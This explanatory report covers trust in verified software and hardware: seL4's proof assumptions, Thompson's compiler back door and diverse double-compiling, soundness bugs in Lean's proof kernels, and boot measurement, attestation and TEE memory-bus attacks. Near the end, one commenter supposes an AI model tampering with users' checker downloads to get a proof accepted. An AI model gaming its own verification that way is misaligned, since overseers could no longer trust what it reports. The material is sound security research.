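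The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The project says this is false, because the model covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. For example, a program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has been using. No other check currently fills this gap.

The last two assumptions are that higher-order logic, which the proofs use, is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proofs correctly. An inconsistency in the logic would be a problem for mathematics in general. Isabelle relies on a small amount of critical code, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. The step from C to binary also uses more automated tools, two of which, in the project's view, offer less assurance than Isabelle.

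### Whether the list is a gain in itself

The seL4 project claims that a complete list of assumptions is valuable because anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. On its page *Verification*, it presents the assumptions as what people should check by hand.

The kernel's history mostly supports this. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the proved code since 2009, but small defects in every unproved part, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The same developers wrote and test the unproved code, so the contrast is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference.

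In its July release notes, the seL4 project (2026) disclosed two security faults that affected verified versions of the kernel. The first, which it rated critical, let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The program needed capabilities that the project's standard toolkits do not give to ordinary components. The second was in the code that switches between threads in hypervisor mode, where one thread could overwrite a register value that another was about to read. Neither fault contradicts the theorem, because the proof assumes that cache operations and thread switching work correctly.

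The faults were in places that the list identifies, but publishing an assumption does not ensure that anyone checks it, and the cache fault had been in every previous version. That fault was also harder to find than you would expect from the list. The kernel had failed to check the memory's status before carrying out the cache operation, so a reviewer who confirmed that the operation itself worked could easily have missed it. Checking the assumption meant checking every place in the kernel that uses such operations. Similarly, "small" and "easy to understand" describe the boot code much better than they do a modern processor.

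Scrutiny eventually focused where the project had said it should. One aim of the July release was to validate assumptions. For the next release, version 17.0.0, the developers audited code that is in verified versions but not covered by the proofs. The seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues found.

The list of assumptions is less useful for timing channels. The assumption about them is already known to be false, so checking it can't help, and the list serves only as a warning. A designer who must keep secrets from a hostile program on the same processor needs some other protection.

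The list does not include wrong specifications. Klein and colleagues considered the cynical objection that a verified program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They replied that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes are easier to spot. The integrity and confidentiality proofs also rule out some serious mistakes, and the project runs tests to see whether the specified behaviour is what the developers intended. But the abstract specification can still allow unwanted behaviour. For example, a kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy its scheduling rule. The more detailed executable specification excludes that kernel, so anyone who cares whether an urgent thread will run has to read that specification.

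### Processors, cores and timing in 2026

The proofs apply to particular versions of seL4 on particular processors, and not every version has all of them.

| Processor | C matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
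| 64-bit Intel | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The 32-bit Arm entry describes the version without support for virtual machines. For the version with that support, the project lists only functional correctness. These details matter to buyers because a product can run seL4 without running a verified version. The July 2026 release also fixed a fault in an unverified Intel version that let a malicious virtual machine and its manager together run their own code inside the kernel.

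In June 2026, Proofcraft completed the RISC-V functional correctness proof for a major seL4 extension that lets designers limit each thread's processor time. For example, a network driver can interrupt a car's control software without delay, but only for a fixed fraction of the time. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof for 64-bit Arm.

All the proofs still assume a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Applications could then use several cores, while each copy would still run one operation at a time, as the existing proofs require.

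Research on timing has two aims. One is to bound how long a kernel call can take, which matters for brakes and flight controls. Researchers calculated such bounds for an older Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. They have recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors. The other aim is to close timing channels. At the September summit, Rob Sison of the University of New South Wales reported progress on proofs of "time protection" and on ways for two domains to communicate in one direction without leaking information back through timing. This work has not yet produced a finished proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks.

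### Verified kernels in use

Heiser reports that seL4 runs in national security systems and in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO, beginning with a model launched in 2024. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited attendees to take over a drone that seL4 protected, and nobody succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the proof because a short contest covers few attacks, but the contest tested the whole drone, not just its kernel. Adoption has been slow because developers must add everything from device drivers upwards to seL4, and few people have the expertise.

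The largest new deployment is in cloud computing, where a hypervisor lets many customers' virtual machines share one computer. Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small verified component for its hypervisor, in December 2025 and made it generally available on its newest Arm-based servers in June 2026. The engine controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, registers and devices, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it, as in Anderson's reference monitor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) credits seL4 and two other verified systems, CertiKOS and SeKVM, as inspirations. Amazon's engineers wrote about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle, covering functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. They also verified the locks that coordinate work between processor cores.

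Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs so far cover only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that Amazon intends to extend them to the engine's other major security components. The proofs assume that the compiler for Rust, the engine's programming language, is correct, whereas the binary proof for seL4 on 32-bit Arm removes the equivalent assumption. Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, while seL4's have been open source since 2014.

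## Trusting the compiler and the proof checker

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler translates the code incorrectly, and the proof itself may be wrong if the checker that accepted it is faulty. Amazon's proofs assume a correct Rust compiler, and seL4's depend on the proof assistant Isabelle. Compilers and proof checkers are unusual final layers because they finish their work before the system runs. A fault in one can affect every system built with it.

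### A back door that the source code does not show

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with a back door that appears nowhere in its source code. He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra material and copy that too.

He then showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source code no longer contains. The C compiler is written in C. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler's source code defines `\n` as `\n`. The character's number comes from the older compiler that compiles the new one. To add `\v`, for a vertical tab, a programmer has to write the number 11 into the source once. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, and every later compiler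 will produce the right number.

The attack combines these two ideas. Thompson made two additions to the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password known to him. The other recognised the compiler's own source code and put both additions back in when compiling it. An attacker can compile this version once, install it, and delete both additions from the source. Anyone who then recompiles the compiler from the clean source still gets the back door.

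Reading the source code of the login program and the compiler doesn't reveal the back door, and recompiling them doesn't remove it. Even the security-cleared programmers that Anderson's panel wanted could not keep the back door out if they used a compiler from elsewhere. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and would be harder to detect at these lower levels.

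### Diverse double-compiling

Many security specialists came to believe that nobody could detect a successful attack of this kind. David A. Wheeler worked out how to detect one in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), starting from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The method needs a second compiler from a different source.

Let *A* be the machine code of the suspect compiler, *s* its supposed source code, and *T* the second compiler. Write *C*(*s*) for the machine code that a compiler *C* produces from *s*. Developers often build the released version of a compiler by having it compile itself. In that case, the tester takes three steps:

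1. Compile *s* with the second compiler to get a new compiler, *X* = *T*(*s*).
2. Compile *s* again, this time with the new compiler, to get *Y* = *X*(*s*).
3. Compare *Y* with *A* bit by bit.

*X* and *A* will normally look different, because different compilers generate different machine code. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they produce the same output from the same input, so *X*(*s*) = *A*(*s*). Since *A* was built by compiling *s* with *A* itself, *A*(*s*) = *A*, and so *Y* = *A*. If *A* contains a hidden back door, the second compiler is unlikely to insert it into *X*, so *Y* will probably lack it and the comparison will fail. If an older compiler built *A*, the tester uses the older compiler's source code in the first step.

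Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under stated assumptions, a match means that the machine code corresponds exactly to the source code. He also proved that an uncorrupted compiler built the way its developers claim will always produce a match. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption is false. The cause may be an attack or something more ordinary.

### What the second compiler has to be like

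Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", but he requires little of it. It must contain nothing that would corrupt the result when it compiles this particular source code. It may be slow, have bugs that don't affect this source, and even carry back doors aimed at other programs. It must also interpret the language as *s* requires. The compiler that *s* describes must always give the same output for the same input.

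Using such a compiler only as a check is safer than using it for everything, because an attacker then has to corrupt both compilers with the same hidden code instead of just one. The tester can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write a simple one and keep it secret, so the attacker has to guess in advance which ones to corrupt. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs only one weakness among the many components the defender must protect.

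Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. Two were small Lisp compilers from earlier research, one clean and one with a login back door like Thompson's. Both could reproduce themselves exactly, so recompiling them would not have exposed the back door. Double-compiling produced a match only for the clean one, and a list of the differences for the other pointed to the login program.

The third, a small C compiler called tcc, failed the comparison at first, but the causes were not malicious. It converted certain numbers incorrectly. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, which held whatever was already in memory. Once Wheeler worked around both problems, the files matched.

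The fourth was GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems, with Intel's compiler as the second compiler. GCC copied the name of its build folder into its own machine code, so both builds had to use the same folder name. Contrary to its documentation, GCC's build process also failed to recompile one of its libraries, and Wheeler spent a long time tracing the resulting mismatch. The trial eventually succeeded, showing that the method works on a large compiler but that false alarms can take a lot of skilled work to resolve.

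A match shows only that the machine code contains nothing that the source code doesn't account for, so someone still has to read the source to check that the compiler is harmless. Reading source code is much easier than reading machine code, but the source has to be available. Extending the method to chips is difficult because testers have no easy way to establish that two chips are identical.

### Small proof kernels

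A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Finding a proof may take years of thought or an enormous search, but checking one is routine. To check a step that concludes *B*, for example, a program may only need to confirm that earlier steps established *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". A fairly small program can check even a proof with millions of steps.

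Designers use this difference to limit what users have to trust. A small proof kernel checks every step, while the tools that search for proofs stay outside it and can be large, faulty or even designed to deceive. The kernel should reject any wrong proof they produce. Its result therefore doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or an AI model found the proof.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* contrasts two ways to build such a system. In HOL Light and Isabelle, a theorem is a special kind of value that programs can create only by calling the kernel's functions. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the search tools write out the whole proof as a certificate, which a checker examines afterwards. This makes it easy for several independent checkers to examine the same proof.

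A proof kernel resembles Anderson's reference monitor. Every theorem must pass through it, and it should be small enough for people to study. His third requirement, protection against tampering, is harder to meet in Lean. Users can write programs that construct proofs, called metaprograms, which run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with it. For proofs from people who might be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend comparator, a tool that exports the proof and checks it separately.

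Users also need to know what the kernel has checked. When Lean accepts a theorem, two blue check marks appear beside it. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, published by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, they mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions and axioms in the file and the files it imports. Readers still have to check that those definitions mean what they expect.

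The check marks also depend on software outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem, whose real proof is famously long. A bug in a function that extracts part of a text string caused the error. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and stressed that the kernel's own rules were not at fault.

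### What a checker cannot prove about itself

Having a proof checker check a proof of its own soundness would not settle doubts about the checker. If it had a serious soundness bug, it might accept a proof of any statement, including the statement that it is sound.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sound proof checker usually cannot verify a proof of its own soundness. According to the theorem, a consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. (This holds for systems whose axioms a computer could list, which includes those of all proof assistants.) Suppose that a checker accepts every valid proof in such a system, and that the system can prove this. If the system could also prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction, it could prove that it contains no such proof and is therefore consistent. By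 Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.

Verifying a checker is still worthwhile, because Gödel's theorem does not rule out a proof that the program follows the rules of its logic. This is an ordinary claim about a program, like the claim that seL4's code matches its specification. The checker's soundness also depends on the rules never leading to a contradiction, and proving that requires stronger assumptions than the logic itself provides.

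Researchers have proved both claims for a version of HOL Light's kernel, using another proof assistant, HOL4. They defined the logic's meaning in set theory, proved that its rules never lead from true statements to false ones, and verified an implementation. Anyone who relies on the result has to accept the set theory and trust HOL4's kernel, but no longer has to worry about ordinary programming mistakes in the verified code.

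Work on Lean has not got as far. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean proofs that is written in Lean, so that its developers can prove things about it. They have verified parts of it and found a soundness bug in the process. The paper argues that testing is poorly suited to finding soundness bugs, because they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought anything could go wrong. A later summary, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, reports that nobody has yet produced a machine-checked proof that Lean's logic is sound, although mathematicians know how to interpret it in set theory.

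### The search for proofs of False

If a kernel accepts a proof of False, the statement that is false by definition, a user can extend that proof to prove any theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. Looking for such proofs is a direct way to test a kernel, and AI models have become good at it.

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes for the fix, explains that exploiting the bug required running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

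A second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file exploited a fault in Lean's kernel and contained no valid argument against the conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

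Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not share the official kernel's bug, so it must have accepted the file for a different reason.

### How one invalid proof passed two checkers

The official kernel's bug was in its handling of definitions that refer to themselves. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary definition to handle the trees inside the list. If the original definition had a parameter that it never used, the auxiliary definition left that parameter out, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. Lean's front end does check it, so ordinary proofs could not trigger the bug, but a metaprogram could bypass the front end and send a malformed definition straight to the kernel.

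Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but de Moura explains that the older version had an unrelated bug. When it checked a projection, which is an expression that picks one field out of a record, it did not verify the name of the record's type. Kumar's file exploited this bug with a malformed expression in the part that the official kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted the file.

The attack was possible because the official kernel's bug left a blind spot that could hold almost anything, including an exploit for another checker such as nanoda. Two exploits placed side by side in one file would not have worked, because each checker would have rejected the one aimed at the other.

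If two checkers must both accept a proof, an invalid proof gets through only when both wrongly accept it. Accidental errors may produce such a proof extremely rarely, but an attacker needs to find only one. Two checkers with different bugs are therefore much safer against mistakes than against someone who studies both of them.

Diverse double-compiling avoids part of this problem because the two compilers have to agree on one piece of source code, and the attacker must corrupt them before knowing which second compiler the tester will use. Someone who submits a proof, however, can examine the checkers first and then design a file that exploits their weaknesses.

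The second checker still made the attack harder, because the attack then required two distinct bugs. Nanoda's developer had fixed one of them the week before the other was discovered. De Moura advised people who depend on independent checking to use current versions of both programs. An old version is particularly risky because attackers can learn from a published fix where to look. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were found then because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

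### How independent the checkers are

More faults emerged in August. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes one in the part of the kernel that determines whether an expression is a proposition. If the kernel could not determine this, it treated the expression as "not a proposition" instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a necessary check. The fault allowed a proof of False, which Nanoda also accepted. The developers had to fix it twice because another file contained a copy of the old code.

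Another fault came from the way the kernel avoided repeating work. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test sometimes fails to recognise that they are. It could therefore find that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, but not that *a* equals *c*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, and once *a*, *b* and *c* were in one group, it reported that *a* equals *c*. Its results therefore depended on which comparisons it had made earlier, and a carefully designed file could use this inconsistency to derive False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits, both of which Nanoda rejected.

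The results for nanoda and for lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, varied from fault to fault:

| Fault in Lean's official system | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (July) | Not affected, but an older version accepted Kumar's file through another bug | Affected |
| Faulty test for propositions (August) | Affected | Believed not to be affected |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions (August) | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
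| Memory corruption in the Lean runtime (August) | Not affected | Not reported |

The July fault affected lean4lean because its developers had adapted the faulty part of the official kernel's code. Translating a program into another language carries over its mistakes. Experiments on independently written programs suggest that even people who write a checker from scratch may make the same mistakes. In a January discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Breitner remarked that checker developers had little to use as a specification except the official kernel.

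Checkers can also depend on the same underlying software. The official kernel uses the Lean runtime, which provides basic services such as memory management, and GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. A fault in either could make the kernel accept a false result even if its own code was correct. Checkers that use neither can catch these errors.

Breitner and others now compare checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs them on a common set of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, including two versions of the official kernel and several variants of other checkers. They were written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine wrongly accepted at least one, and the rest gave no verdict on some. Many of the tests reproduce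 known kinds of bugs, so a checker with a perfect score could still have a new kind of bug.

The arena also provides good evidence that the repaired faults did not undermine existing mathematics, because the corrected official kernel and more than 20 other entries accept all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check the library and the fastest entry took about one minute, so rechecking a proof with another program requires little computation.

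### A verified program and the code around it

AI agents created lean-zip by rewriting zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in the proof assistant Lean. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), lean-zip passed the test suite and the AI proved it correct. The main theorem is that decompressing the compressor's output returns the original data, for any data up to a size limit. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so tests remain useful for showing that the compressor makes data smaller.

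Kiran Gopinathan tested the program and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He first removed the theorems and documentation, because the AI agent doing the testing might give up early if it knew the code had been verified. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers, which repeatedly run software on altered input files. In about 19 hours, they ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code.

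They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the unverified ZIP parser, which accepted the size listed in an archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime. To store a block of data, the runtime requests enough memory for the data plus 24 bytes for its own use. A malicious archive could have a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 gives 2⁶⁴ + 23, but a 64-bit sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so the runtime requested only 23 bytes. The program could then write far beyond the end of that space. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

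The parser could have been verified too, so its fault was a gap in coverage. The runtime fault is harder to avoid because even a thoroughly verified Lean program depends on the runtime. Gopinathan compares the result with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages but some in the unverified front end. In both cases, the proofs held up well and the remaining risk was in code they did not cover.

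### How much belongs in a proof kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the false Collatz disproof with *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He noted that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but questioned why systems like Lean put so much into their kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in support for self-referential definitions and for evaluating recursive functions. HOL Light and Isabelle construct these outside the kernel from simpler principles, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in the construction should lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

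The 2026 bugs support Paulson's argument. The July fault was in the kernel's support for self-referential definitions, and the exploits of the equality fault also depended on that support. A kernel without it would have had far fewer places for such faults. HOL Light's kernel has only about 500 lines of code.

Hacker News commenters on the post gave reasons for the larger kernels. HOL Light only needs to deliver theorems and can discard the proofs. Users of Lean and Rocq want complete proofs they can store and recheck, and they often want to run the programs those proofs contain. If the kernel can evaluate functions itself, a proof does not have to spell out every step of a calculation. Some commenters thought these benefits did not justify a larger kernel, and one preferred a simple kernel with extensions that developers have proved correct.

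Lean's developers are keeping the larger kernel and adding more checks around it. The Lean FRO roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a simple command for rechecking a finished proof with the official kernel or an alternative. A "paranoid" setting will run all the kernels that come with Lean, including new ones that others developed independently. The developers also plan to let users skip the kernel's checks while building a project and run a checker of their choice afterwards. Independent checking, which is now mostly for experts, would then become routine.

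They have also added checks inside the kernel. When a user defines a new data type, the kernel generates rules for reasoning about it. It used to install these rules without checking them, but since August it has verified that they fit together. This would catch some unknown faults in the code that generates the rules, although a bug in the kernel's basic type checker could still affect both that code and the new check.

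Shrinking a kernel and adding more kernels protect against different problems. A smaller Lean kernel would not have prevented the faults in the runtime or in GMP, but an independent checker built on other software can catch them. Extra checkers help less when the rules are complicated and every developer learns them from the same official code. A simpler logic would make it easier to write truly independent checkers, so the two approaches could reinforce each other.

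One participant in the Hacker News discussion worried that an AI model trying to get a proof accepted might tamper with the way users obtain their checker, which could be easier than finding a flaw in the checker's logic. Shipping several kernels together with Lean is convenient, but someone who corrupted that download could alter all of them. Users with the most at stake should get at least one checker from a separate source.

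## Hardware roots of trust

A proof about a kernel is only useful on a machine that is running that kernel. Someone who can write to the disk could replace seL4 with a modified copy, and the proofs would not apply to it. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the processor. Computer makers therefore build in hardware components that check or record which software starts and can report the result to people elsewhere.

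### Where the chain of checks starts

Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) points out that a computer's software can't be trusted to report what the computer is running. Suppose a security scanner looks for changes to the operating system. It reads the system's files by calling the operating system, so an altered system can return the original files. An operating system that tries to check the firmware beneath it has the same problem. Every program depends on lower layers to read memory and disks, so a malicious lower layer can give it false data.

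The checks therefore have to start with the first code that runs when the power comes on and work upwards, with each layer examining the next before starting it. Manufacturers put this first code in read-only memory inside the chip, where software cannot change it. They also fix keys in the chip, often by burning tiny fuses. The code and keys form the root of trust. Nothing in the machine checks them, and a mistake in the read-only code lasts as long as the chip.

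### Verified boot and measured boot

AMD's EPYC server processors show how such a chain works. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how a small security processor on the same chip starts before the main cores:

1. The security processor runs its read-only code, which finds a bootloader in a memory chip on the motherboard, checks it and loads it.
2. The bootloader checks and loads modules that set up the hardware, including the main memory.
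3. Firmware for managing protected virtual machines replaces those modules.
4. The main cores start, and load the server's own firmware and then its operating system or hypervisor.

In verified boot, each stage checks the next, usually by verifying a digital signature, and starts it only if the check passes. The manufacturer signs the code with a private key, and the chip stores information that identifies the matching public key. The public key can be used to check signatures but not to create them. If an attacker changes one byte of the bootloader, the signature no longer matches and the machine stops.

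In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage's code and then starts that stage, whether or not the code is good. A hash is a short number computed from the code. It identifies the code because nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of code with the same hash.

With verified boot, whoever holds the signing key decides in advance which code is acceptable. Measured boot leaves that decision to whoever reads the record later, which is useful when people disagree about what is acceptable or change their minds. For example, an old bootloader with a newly discovered flaw still has a valid signature, so it may pass verified boot, but anyone who knows its hash can spot it in the record. Many machines use both methods.

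### A record that later software cannot erase

A malicious bootloader would want to delete its own entry from the record. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most modern PCs, prevents this by keeping the record in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to these registers during the boot. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

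where ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end.

For example, a machine might start in three stages: firmware, a bootloader and a kernel, with hashes *F*, *B* and *K*. The register starts at zero. An attacker has replaced the bootloader with a malicious one whose hash is *B*′.

| Step | Normal boot | Boot with the malicious bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Root measures the firmware | *R*₁ = hash(0 ‖ *F*) | *R*₁ = hash(0 ‖ *F*) |
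| Firmware measures the bootloader | *R*₂ = hash(*R*₁ ‖ *B*) | *R*₂′ = hash(*R*₁ ‖ *B*′) |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | *R*₃ = hash(*R*₂ ‖ *K*) | *R*₃′ = hash(*R*₂′ ‖ *K*), if it claims to have loaded the normal kernel |

The firmware measures the malicious bootloader before starting it, so *R*₂′ is already in the register when the attacker's code first runs. That code can load a malicious kernel and submit the normal kernel's hash, *K*. But *R*₂′ differs from *R*₂, so the final value differs from *R*₃. To end with *R*₃, the attacker would need a number *x* such that hash(*R*₂′ ‖ *x*) = hash(*R*₂ ‖ *K*), which would give two different inputs the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, finding *x* by guesswork would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Submitting extra measurements doesn't help, because the last one would still have to produce *R*₃. Restarting the machine resets the register to zero, but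 then the firmware measures the bootloader again.

A malicious stage can falsify the record of everything after it, but not its own record, because an earlier stage has already measured it. The exception is the first code to run. Nothing earlier measures it, so if it is malicious, it can submit false measurements from the start.

The record also covers software only as it was when loaded. *TPM-Attest* (2026) notes that such measurements miss code an attacker injects into a running program. Even a flawless record can include unsafe software, since a hash identifies a program without showing whether it is safe.

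### Attestation

Someone who rents a remote server cannot inspect its registers directly, and the server's operator could send a false copy of them. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign the registers' contents. Attestation matters most for trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas that keep a program or virtual machine private even from the software that runs the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The customer might be searching private records or training an AI model.

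Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the process for AMD's technology, which protects whole virtual machines. As the server loads the customer's virtual machine, the security processor hashes each page of its initial memory into a "launch measurement". It uses a chain like the TPM's, but also includes each page's address and permissions. Attestation then works as follows:

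1. The customer sends the virtual machine a random number.
2. The virtual machine requests a report containing that number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
3. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets in the chip's fuses and from the versions of its firmware.
4. The customer obtains certificates from AMD. AMD's root key has signed an intermediate key, which has signed a certificate for this particular chip's key.
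5. The customer checks the certificates and the signature. The customer also checks that the launch measurement is the expected one, that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough.

The customer should send secrets only after that. The customer has to build the same software, byte for byte, to know which measurement to expect. A date embedded in one file is enough to prevent a match, much as the name of a build folder did in Wheeler's test of GCC.

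The signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed the report. AMD's certificate is the customer's evidence that the key is inside a real chip and not a program imitating one. If AMD certified a key for an imitation, or a thief stole AMD's root key, the customer could not tell. The customer also has to trust AMD to have built the chip without a back door and written the security processor's firmware without serious flaws. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, accept that the technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". This is often a good trade, because the customer would otherwise have to trust the cloud provider's administrators, hypervisor and management software. But a single flaw at the manufacturer can affect every customer at once.

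Attestation also does not usually establish where a machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

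### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Customers usually have to trust the root without being able to examine it. For example, Shen and Qin report that AMD publishes nothing about how its chips protect their most important secret. Two open-source projects publish their designs so outsiders can study them.

OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip. Google developed it with partners, and the British non-profit lowRISC maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that the company expected to have it in its data centres later that year. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first version. The developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night.

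Caliptra is a block of circuitry that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, such as processors and AI accelerators. It gives a chip an identity, measured boot and attestation. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts it, released version 2.1 in October 2025, and developers were working on version 2.2 in August 2026.

Publishing a design lets outsiders find logical mistakes, but some weaknesses appear only in the physical chip. For example, a chip's power consumption may reveal its keys, or a well-timed electrical disturbance may make it skip a check. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested OpenTitan's prototype and production chips for such weaknesses. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements.

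Neither inspection nor testing of samples establishes that the chip in a particular laptop matches the published design. Wheeler's double-compiling is hard to extend to hardware for the same reason. Users of an open chip can rely less on the designer, but they still have to trust the factory and the rest of the machine. An open root of trust would not have stopped the attacks of 2025, which exploited the way large processors encrypt their main memory.

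### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

A TEE's data sits in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts it on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. Intel's early TEEs for PCs used strong encryption whose output varied with every write, but they covered only a small amount of memory. Server TEEs had to cover far more, so Intel and AMD chose a faster method in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. They also gave up reliable detection of old data that an attacker has put back.

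These choices left the data exposed to anyone who could connect equipment to the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. The manufacturers did not claim to stop such attackers. Many people also thought the attacks were impractical outside a well-equipped laboratory, and earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that used much cheaper equipment:

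| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, the company Synkhronix | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing |

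In WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and the rest of the computer. WireTap and TEE.fail observed the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM interfered with it. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers, so the problem was not confined to old machines. SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect virtual machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the cost range for WireTap and TEE.fail, and KU Leuven gives the figure for Battering RAM.

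The most damaging attack on attestation was *TEE.fail*, in which Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an Intel signing key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as trusted and fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer, even a computer with no protection. A customer who followed every verification step would accept the report.

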